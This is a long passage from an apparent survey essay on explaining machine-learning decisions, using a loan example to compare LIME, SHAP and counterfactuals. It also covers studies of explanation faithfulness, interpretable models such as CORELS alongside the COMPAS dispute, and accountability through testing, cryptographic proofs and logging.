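SHAP usually averages over many reference cases from the training data, which makes the choice of reference cases harder to see but doesn't remove it. Common implementations also treat the inputs as independent when they fill in values, even where the inputs are related.

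Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than other methods did, but these results are stronger evidence that SHAP's explanations are plausible than that they are faithful to the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. They want the change to be as small as possible, and they find it by minimising

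λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real person, x′ the altered one and y′ the desired output. The search holds the model fixed, looks for a suitable x′, and increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Starting again from other random points can produce several different counterfactuals for the same person.

The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €10,000, a rise of €15,000 counts as 1.5. This distance favours answers that change only a few inputs.

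The paper shows how much depends on the distance d, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each student, the search looks for the nearest version of that student with an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, it lowered one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6. With the rescaled distance, it left that average alone and lowered the student's exam score from 48 to 32.4.

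Three single changes would each have brought the refused applicant over the line of 20 points:

- With an income of €55,000, the score would be 55 − 35 = 20.
- With no missed payment, it would be 40.
- With an unflagged postcode, it would be 25.

It isn't obvious which of these changes is smallest. If most applicants have the same value for a yes/no input, as they probably do for missed payments, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Somebody has to decide how far a clean record is from a missed payment, or one postcode from another. Wachter and colleagues treat their distance measure as a starting point that users should refine for each task, and suggest giving people several counterfactuals instead of one.

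### Did the postcode matter?

The three methods give the refused applicant different answers about the postcode, although none of the calculations contains a mistake.

| Method | Result for the postcode | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Between 0 and −20 | Average effect of the flag among similar applicants |
| Shapley value | −10 | Share of the gap between this applicant and a chosen reference |
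| Counterfactual: change postcode | Approval | Whether this change alone is enough |
| Counterfactual: earn €55,000 | Not mentioned | Whether a different change is enough |

The disagreement comes from the 20 points that the applicant loses only because a missed payment and a flagged postcode occur together. Nothing in the formula assigns these points to one input or the other. The Shapley calculation gives 10 to each when the reference applicant has neither. LIME splits them according to how common missed payments are among the variants. A counterfactual does not split them, because removing either the missed payment or the postcode flag saves all 20.

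"Did the postcode matter?" combines several questions. An applicant who wants to know whether the postcode was decisive needs the counterfactual that changes the postcode. Something like LIME's average would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much the postcode flag affects similar borrowers. An applicant who sees only "postcode: −10" on a refusal letter cannot tell which question the lender has answered.

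A counterfactual can also omit a factor that affected the decision. An applicant who hears only that €55,000 would have been enough might conclude that the postcode played no part. In the law school example, some students' counterfactuals changed their race to white, which revealed that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

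### Explanations of a scrambled network

The loan formula is short enough to check these answers by hand. For a large network, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers have looked for conditions that any faithful explanation should meet.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods for drawing saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map at each stage. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change drastically. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, leaving no real pattern to learn, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

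The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. The maps still looked reasonable because most people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

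Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its output still showed the shape of the bird after several rounds of scrambling, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative contributions had disappeared almost at once.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. If an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. This weakens the verdict against Guided Backpropagation, but it does not show that visual inspection is a reliable test. Passing a sanity check is also weak evidence that a map is accurate,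 since a map can change with the model's weights and still misrepresent them.

### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal according to one explanation, but had made refusal less likely according to another.

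The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where the inputs are words. Most pairs agreed on the identity and position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were large patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels hardly agreed (0.001).

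The loan example suggests caution in treating this disagreement as a failure, because methods that measure different things can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that the raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. They did expect the methods to agree on which inputs were most important. How people resolve the conflicts seems more worrying. In a follow-up study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

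Even a single method can conflict with itself if the lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be all of the following:

- *faithful*, so that it reflects the model in question;
- *stable*, so that it survives retraining;
- *complete*, so that it ranks every input above or below every other.

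The computer-checked proof takes a few lines. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, two equally good models can rely on them in opposite order. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, which makes it unstable, and a complete ranking cannot avoid this by treating the two inputs as tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. For a common type of model made of many small decision trees, the paper's formula for the distortion is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.8, one of two equally useful inputs gets about 2.8 times as much credit as the other.

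They say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and they recommend averaging those values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where inputs are interchangeable. That would suit a researcher who wants to know what predicts default. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because an average over 25 models does not describe the one used to refuse the loan, unless the lender decides with all 25. The instability comes from the training, and an applicant might reasonably object to that more than to the explanation.

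### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) object more directly to SHAP in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Readers cannot in general infer from a positive share that raising the input would raise the output, or from a share of zero that changing the input would do nothing, though people often make both inferences.

The loan shows how the second one can fail. Suppose SHAP explains the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Against the same clean reference applicant, the missed payment and the postcode each get −½ and income gets 0. Income gets 0 because the lender would also refuse someone on €50,000 who had missed a payment and lived in a flagged postcode. Yet the applicant could have got the loan by earning €55,000.

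The theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete*, so that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and *linear*, so that an input which doesn't interact with others gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Imagine someone who uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity the worst-case probability of not reporting a fall when there isn't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

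specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, which already meets this limit, so the attribution adds nothing the person can rely on. This is because completeness ties the shares to the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, some model has both, because its behaviour elsewhere can compensate.

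This holds only for models that can represent almost any function, as neural networks can. For a linear model the attributions are reliable. The worst case might also be rare in practice, so the paper tests the methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, the experiments used ten trained networks and 20 test cases, and varied one input at a time to measure how the output actually responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks may have learned fairly simple functions, but no method beat guessing on images.

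People do draw these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit to patients.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) extends the question to other kinds of explanation. It considers a user who knows what type of model the lender has and has seen one prediction. Many models are compatible with that knowledge, and the paper defines an explanation as *informative* if it narrows down how those models could classify other people.

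SHAP values are not informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of some size. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function. These explanations become informative when the user also knows that the tree is shallow, or that the function cannot change too quickly. For example, a loan applicant who learns that an income of €55,000 would have led to approval cannot infer anything about €56,000 without a similar assumption. If the lender also guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, the applicant can infer that every income above €55,000 would have been enough.

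The paper presents its results as support for the conjecture that only simple models allow useful local explanations for every case. This seems to count against the claim that post-hoc methods work on any model, but it does not rule out using them on opaque models, because "simple" here means shallow or slow to change, and a network can have that property while being far too large for a person to follow. A lender could therefore keep an opaque model and still give informative explanations, provided it could guarantee how the model behaves between the cases it explains.

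### Worse explanations for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but much less accurate for a minority. Suppose a simple model used to explain a lender's decisions reproduces them for 95% of 900 applicants from one group and 75% of 100 applicants from another. Its overall fidelity is 93%, and anyone who sees only that figure will trust the explanations too much for the smaller group.

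*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations match a model's predictions equally well for different groups, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, two types of opaque model and four explanation methods. This match, called fidelity, differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it fell as much as 21% below the average. Retraining the explanation models to give more weight to the groups they explained badly often shrank the gaps but did not remove them. In a simulation, larger gaps could also make people's decisions less accurate for some groups than for others.

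The gaps affect how fair the original model appears. Suppose a simple model imitates the lender that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but itself approves 58% and 50%. The difference in approval rates shrinks from 20 points to 8. The simple model is 2 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B, and the difference between these errors, 12 points, exactly equals the reduction. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this holds generally. An explanation can therefore accidentally make a model look fairer than it is. People can also design explanations to hide bias, which researchers call "fairwashing".

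### What defenders can reply

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model and then testing that directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, you can change the watermark many times and see whether the output changes. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs being tested, so this works best for narrow questions. For the applicant's postcode, two runs are enough, one with the flag and one without.

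Another reply is to give related inputs a single attribution as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions of a few correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed in those cases. In the loan example, treating the missed payment and the postcode as one item gives it −35 and income −10, whatever the order. The applicant would learn that the two penalties work together, which isn't clear from their separate figures of −25 and −10.

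Defenders can also change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, with a weight the developer can adjust. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is a poor substitute for testing whether explanations are faithful to the model.

Lastly, lenders could report how wrong an explanation is. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate its own error from the variants it has already generated, and that users could see the estimate. In the loan example the estimate would be 5 points, which is much more reassuring for an applicant who scores 60 than for one who scores 22. Balagopalan and colleagues would want the error for each group as well as the average.

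Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that no such repair is enough, because post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output. On this view, someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. This seems right about LIME, whose coefficients belong to a substitute model. It is too strong for SHAP, whose values follow from the model's own outputs by an exact formula when they are calculated without approximation. It is also too strong for counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can confirm by entering the altered application, although confirming one does not show that the decision should be reversed.

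The reply about narrow questions works only for faults that somebody already suspects, and the argument about knowledge was mainly about unsuspected ones. Nobody would have thought to ask whether the word "Posting" led the model to classify a text as atheist. LIME highlighted the word anyway, and it didn't need to be reliable in general, because the researchers could then check the word against the training data. Günther and colleagues likewise see uninformative explanations as less of a problem in debugging and exploration than in legal settings, where the recipient expects to be able to rely on them. A developer can treat an attribution as a lead and run the model again to check it, but a refused applicant usually has only the letter to go on.

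## Using only models that people can follow

An applicant refused a loan could check the lender's reasons directly if the model were simple enough to read. Rudin argues that institutions should normally use such models for high-stakes decisions and should stop relying on explanations of opaque ones.

Rudin first argues that an explanation which always agreed with the opaque model would be equivalent to it, so the institution could use the explanation and discard the model. A simpler explanation must sometimes disagree with the model, and in those cases it is wrong. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, so Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. Like Leonelli's objection, this argument applies to LIME but not to a counterfactual that someone has checked on the model itself.

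Rudin suggests a possible legal rule that would bar organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both versions would allow an opaque model that is more accurate. But Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed one, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. The rule's effect therefore depends on how accurate interpretable models can be.

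### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

Traditional methods of building readable models add one condition at a time, choosing whichever improves the model most at that step, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would have worked as well. Newer methods search for the best model of a given kind.

CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues introduced in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), builds lists of if-then rules. It minimises

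share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 34% of cases, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that lowers the error to 33.5% would raise the total to 0.375, so CORELS keeps the shorter list.

There are far too many possible lists to test each one, but CORELS can rule out many without testing them. The first rule that matches a person settles the prediction, so later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes. If two opening rules already misclassify 36% of all cases, every list that begins with them will total at least 0.38, and CORELS can discard them all. Once CORELS has tested or eliminated every list, the best one is provably optimal, though only on the training data and for the conditions CORELS was given.

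For defendants in Broward County, Florida, the search took less than a minute. It produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
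4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In tests on cases held back from training, CORELS was right 66.5% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, was right 66.0% of the time.

A *scoring system* adds up small whole numbers of points, which people can do in their heads. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. RiskSLIM, a method that Rudin helped to develop, chooses points between −10 and 10 to fit the data, with a penalty for each input it uses. One of its models predicts rearrest from five facts, each of which adds or subtracts one point. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model tends to produce a less accurate scoring system.

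A *generalised additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds the results. Readers can inspect each curve on a graph. The curve for income, for example, could rise steeply up to €30,000 and then flatten out. Separate curves miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs, as LIME's sum did with the loan formula. Some additive models therefore include terms for pairs of inputs, which readers can view as contour plots.

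### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected every claim of bias, using a different definition of fairness. It held that a high-risk label should be right about equally often for both races, and that COMPAS passed this test. Both sides can be right about the numbers, as an invented example shows:

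| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High-risk label is right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Labelled high risk, of those who do not reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |

The label is equally reliable for both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is almost four times as likely to receive it if they are in group A. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect label cannot have the same reliability, false positive rate and false negative rate in both.

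ProPublica also used a regression to argue that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar records. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) objects that this regression assumed that each year of age has the same effect. COMPAS's documentation describes such an effect, but the scores do not seem to fit it. The lowest scores at each age fell by about 0.056 points a year until age 33, and by 0.021 a year after 50. Because age and race are correlated in the data, a regression that models age incorrectly can attribute part of age's effect to race. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

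Their reconstruction is also guesswork. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That criticism seems fair for the regression but not for the error rates, which anyone can calculate from labels and outcomes without knowing the formula.

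Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Rudin cites a case that the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described in *The New York Times* in 2017. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high score. He found that one answer on his questionnaire had been entered wrongly. But COMPAS's weights were a trade secret, so he could not show how much the error mattered, and could not get it corrected.

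Such errors are probably common, because COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 75% of questionnaires will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas a judge reading the four-line list could see what it leaves out.

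COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The case mainly supports disclosure. A comparison with complex machine learning is more relevant to Rudin's argument. On the Broward County data, CORELS was as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

### Why a simple model might exist

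Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. With a finite dataset, many different models are often nearly as accurate as the best one. The set of all such models is called the *Rashomon set*. If it is large and its models make varied predictions, a simpler function can probably approximate some of them well, so the set probably contains a simple model too.

Rudin presents this as a conjecture about typical datasets. It is most plausible where outcomes are hard to predict, as with rearrest, because no model can then be much more accurate than the others. It is less plausible for recognising a face in a photograph, where a short rule would make many mistakes that the best models avoid.

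A large Rashomon set can also contain models that make different predictions about the same person. Two models that are each right about 66% of defendants could disagree about as many as 68% of them, if they were never wrong about the same person. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret without losing accuracy. But a defendant who would be released under one model and detained under another might want a better reason for the choice than ease of interpretation.

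### Accuracy on tables of data

In Rudin's experience, the choice of method makes little difference when the inputs are meaningful columns such as income or age. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did equally well, and an additive model won a prize. In a project on power failures in New York, methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, which helped them find and correct errors in the data.

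Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested a new generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites their results as strong evidence against such a trade-off, and itself compares 16 interpretable methods, but no opaque models, on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), a type of additive model, performed best in that comparison. For yes/no predictions, most of the other methods were hard to tell apart in performance, and no property of a dataset reliably indicated which would do best, so a lender would have to try several.

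A broader comparison is less favourable to interpretable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and rated methods with Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the full standings from the end of October 2026, which include these four methods:

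| Method | Rating | Expected wins against EBM | Error that the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| LightGBM, many small decision trees | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM, an additive model | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

A tabular foundation model learns from a huge number of tables and then makes predictions for a new one without further training. Such models have improved quickly, but nobody can follow their calculations. A 21% reduction in error would take an EBM's error on a dataset from 0.100 to 0.079, for example. Forgoing that reduction is a real loss of accuracy, which makes it hard to defend the general claim that opaque models have no advantage on tables.

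The average hides large differences between datasets, however. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets, on one of which logistic regression scored 0.701 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.716 for XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. On another, the scores were 0.224 and 0.638. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worst when many inputs interact and remain competitive on small tables. This variation favours Rudin's weaker proposal, since a lender required to report the accuracy of both kinds of model would reveal the gap for its own applicants.

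These benchmarks may also exaggerate the practical advantage of opaque models. TabArena includes only problems where a random split between training and test cases is appropriate. Testing on such a split would not have revealed the asthma problem in the pneumonia project, which people noticed because the rules were readable.

### Images, long models and discrimination

Rudin's case is weakest for images, where the inputs are pixels and no single pixel means anything on its own. One response is a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in those images. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The comparisons determine the answer, but the network has learned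 its own measure of similarity, so a person may not be able to tell why it treats two throats as alike.

A *concept bottleneck* model first converts an image into concepts people understand, such as "striped wing", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. An expert can correct a mistaken concept and see how the answer changes. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses written captions instead of a fixed list of concepts, so nobody has to choose them in advance. A person can follow the second step in both designs, but the first still depends on an opaque network.

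Even tables can be too long to follow. Rudin replies that a long model can still give short reasons. A lender might have hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions, such as a recent missed payment and a high proportion of late accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only one ground that applies, because it is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if the applicant fixes that problem, another ground might still apply, and a regulator would have to read all of them.

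Additive models can be unreadable too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contours EBMs learn are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair of inputs to a simple smooth shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with pairwise terms. The EBM's rating in TabArena may therefore overstate what a readable model can achieve.

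Finally, a readable model can still discriminate. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. Rudin and colleagues showed that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They reply that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see the model. The four-line list at least shows plainly that it treats young men differently from young women, and someone then has to defend the difference.

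### Language models that are interpretable by design

Most researchers who want to understand a language model study the internals of an existing one. A few build models whose structure is meant to be readable from the start, and the most ambitious so far is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, then inserted a concept bottleneck just before the model's output. The score for each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see which concepts raised the word's score and increase or reduce a concept's influence.

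A strict bottleneck loses any information that the concepts do not cover, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Steerling-8B therefore has extra channels for everything else, and part of each prediction passes through them without a readable label. The network that determines which concepts are active is also opaque. A user can learn that the concept "legal advice" contributed to a word, but not why the model activated that concept. By the standard of the rule list, the model is only partly interpretable.

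On average benchmark performance, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The bottleneck made the models slightly worse, but this gap did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted concepts more accurately. The leading commercial models have far more than eight billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the pattern continues at that size.

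Researchers still disagree about how to design the extra channels. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares four kinds of bottleneck in small language models and argues that training the extra channel to avoid concept information, as Steerling does, wastes some of the channel's capacity. The paper's alternative lets the channel reuse that information, but requires that changing a concept have the same effect on the full model as on the readable part. Otherwise, the extra channel could cancel out a user's correction.

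Another approach, sparse training, forces most of a network's connections to zero, so that each unit depends on only a few others and people can trace small circuits through the network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey from January, reports that both sparse networks and concept bottlenecks typically do worse than ordinary models on large, complex tasks. Steerling-8B, which came out later, narrows that gap for small concept-bottleneck models. Rudin's rule would currently have little effect on the most capable language models, because no interpretable alternative performs as well.

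## Relying on tests and on people who must answer for results

An institution that has no interpretable substitute for its opaque model can, instead of explaining the model, show that it works or name someone who will answer for its failures. Several philosophers think that good evidence of reliability is enough to justify using an opaque system. Other scholars, mostly in law and computer science, rely on duties, records and penalties.

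### Medicines without a known mechanism

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) compares opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory may fail in practice. If a hospital chose a less accurate diagnostic model because doctors could follow it, patients would face more diagnostic errors for the sake of a kind of understanding that medicine often does without.

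Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to know whether an output is justified, whether the model discriminates, or what to do when the model and a doctor disagree. Error rates, checks of the training data and comparisons of results between groups can also serve these purposes. Anyone who demands interpretability therefore has to say what it is for and why the substitutes fall short. Caruana could do this in the pneumonia project, where he worried about faults that nobody had thought to test for.

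Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. The believer need not understand the process, just as people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Evidence that an algorithm is reliable can come from checks on the software, tests of whether small disturbances upset its results, its record in earlier use, and expert judgement. They add that a doctor with a trustworthy prediction still has to decide what is right for the patient.

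Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about neural networks and language models in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want experts to certify these systems by checking outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of seeking explanations afterwards. They also distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which needs only consistent performance that others can verify.

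The comparison with medicine implies a higher standard for AI developers than it may seem to. A new drug normally reaches patients only after trials for a particular condition and dose, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects. Aspirin came into use long before this system existed, so its early history is not much of a model. A developer who has only tested a model on old records has done much less than drug makers normally do. London's argument supports using opaque models that have passed something like a trial, but gives little support for using those that haven't.

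### What a good test score leaves out

A test measures performance only on cases like the ones tested. Suppose an employer runs a hiring filter on 10,000 past applications, and its decisions match a careful expert review on 95% of them. Fifty of the applicants have foreign qualifications, and the filter gets 40 of those wrong. These errors lower the overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so nobody notices them. If the employer then opens an office where most applicants trained abroad, the filter could be wrong about most of them.

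A reliabilist can reply that the filter was never reliable for the new office and that the employer should have tested it again. That is correct, but somebody has to notice that the situation has changed in a way that matters, which is easier if they know what the filter relies on.

A reliable system can also wrong an individual. Each of the 500 misjudged applicants can accept that the filter is 95% accurate and still complain about their rejection. Even an applicant whom the filter judged correctly may have a complaint if it used evidence that an employer should not use. Grant, Behrends and Basl describe this kind of wrong.

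Defenders of reliability can point out that human recruiters also wrong people. If recruiters would have misjudged 1,200 of the 10,000 applicants, going back to them to get better reasons would mean 700 more mistakes. This is a strong argument for using the filter, but it doesn't justify leaving the 500 applicants the filter misjudges without a way to get their cases corrected.

### Are human deciders any easier to understand?

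*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics apply a double standard to algorithms and people. We let judges and recruiters explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, without asking what happened in their brains, even though people are often wrong about why they did something. The paper argues that we should ask algorithms for about the same kind of explanation, not a full account of their internal workings.

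New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish figures on how the software treats different groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that no law requires them to disclose bias among human reviewers. An applicant who would rather have a human read their CV therefore has no way to tell whether that is the safer choice.

The charge of a double standard is convincing against anyone who demands complete transparency from machines alone, but less so against anyone who asks machines for some reasons. You can question a recruiter, who may reconsider, and a recruiter's prejudices affect only the applications on one desk. A popular hiring filter can repeat the same mistake for hundreds of employers. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says one reason for special concern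 about AI is that its harms can spread very widely and quickly. One could also remove the double standard by asking more of people, for example by making recruiters write down their scores and reasons before they compare candidates.

### Proving that a rule was followed

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, doubt that publishing a system's code would do much for accountability. Most people cannot read it, it may expose trade secrets or help people to game the system, and it does not establish that the institution actually ran that code. They propose that institutions use cryptography to prove that they followed a fixed procedure, without revealing what it is. The lender with the secret formula could do this as follows:

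1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to its formula. This is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the formula from it, and the lender cannot later swap in a different formula without anyone noticing.
2. With each decision, the lender supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*. Anyone can check this proof, which establishes that the committed formula gives this result for this applicant's data but discloses nothing else about the formula.
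3. If a court or regulator wants to examine the formula itself, it can order the lender to open the envelope and check the contents against the commitment.

A refused applicant would then know that the lender had not invented a rule for them alone. Some procedures, such as the US visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues discuss, also involve chance. For these, the institution must commit to its source of random numbers as well, since officials could otherwise keep drawing until they liked the result.

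The proof establishes *procedural regularity*, meaning that the institution fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, but the rule can still be terrible. The Australian government could have supplied a flawless proof that its Robodebt system averaged everyone's income in the same way. A proof would not have helped the loan applicant whose record contained a missed payment that never happened, because the lender would have applied the right formula to a false record. The lender could also prove that race is not an input, but the postcode might carry much of the same information.

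The scheme therefore needs someone with the authority to open the envelope and the competence to judge what is inside. Producing a proof also takes far more computing power than making the decision, which matters little for a three-term formula but a great deal for a large language model.

### Duties, logs, audits and penalties

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum that can impose consequences. For an AI decision, someone must clearly have this duty. If several firms share it without a clear division, each can blame the others.

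The duty holder also needs records good enough to reconstruct the decision. Piernot and Jankov, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that companies which connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later adjustments. Providers update or replace the models they host, so a company that tested a system in spring may be using a different model by autumn. Without version records, it may be unable to tell which model produced a disputed result.

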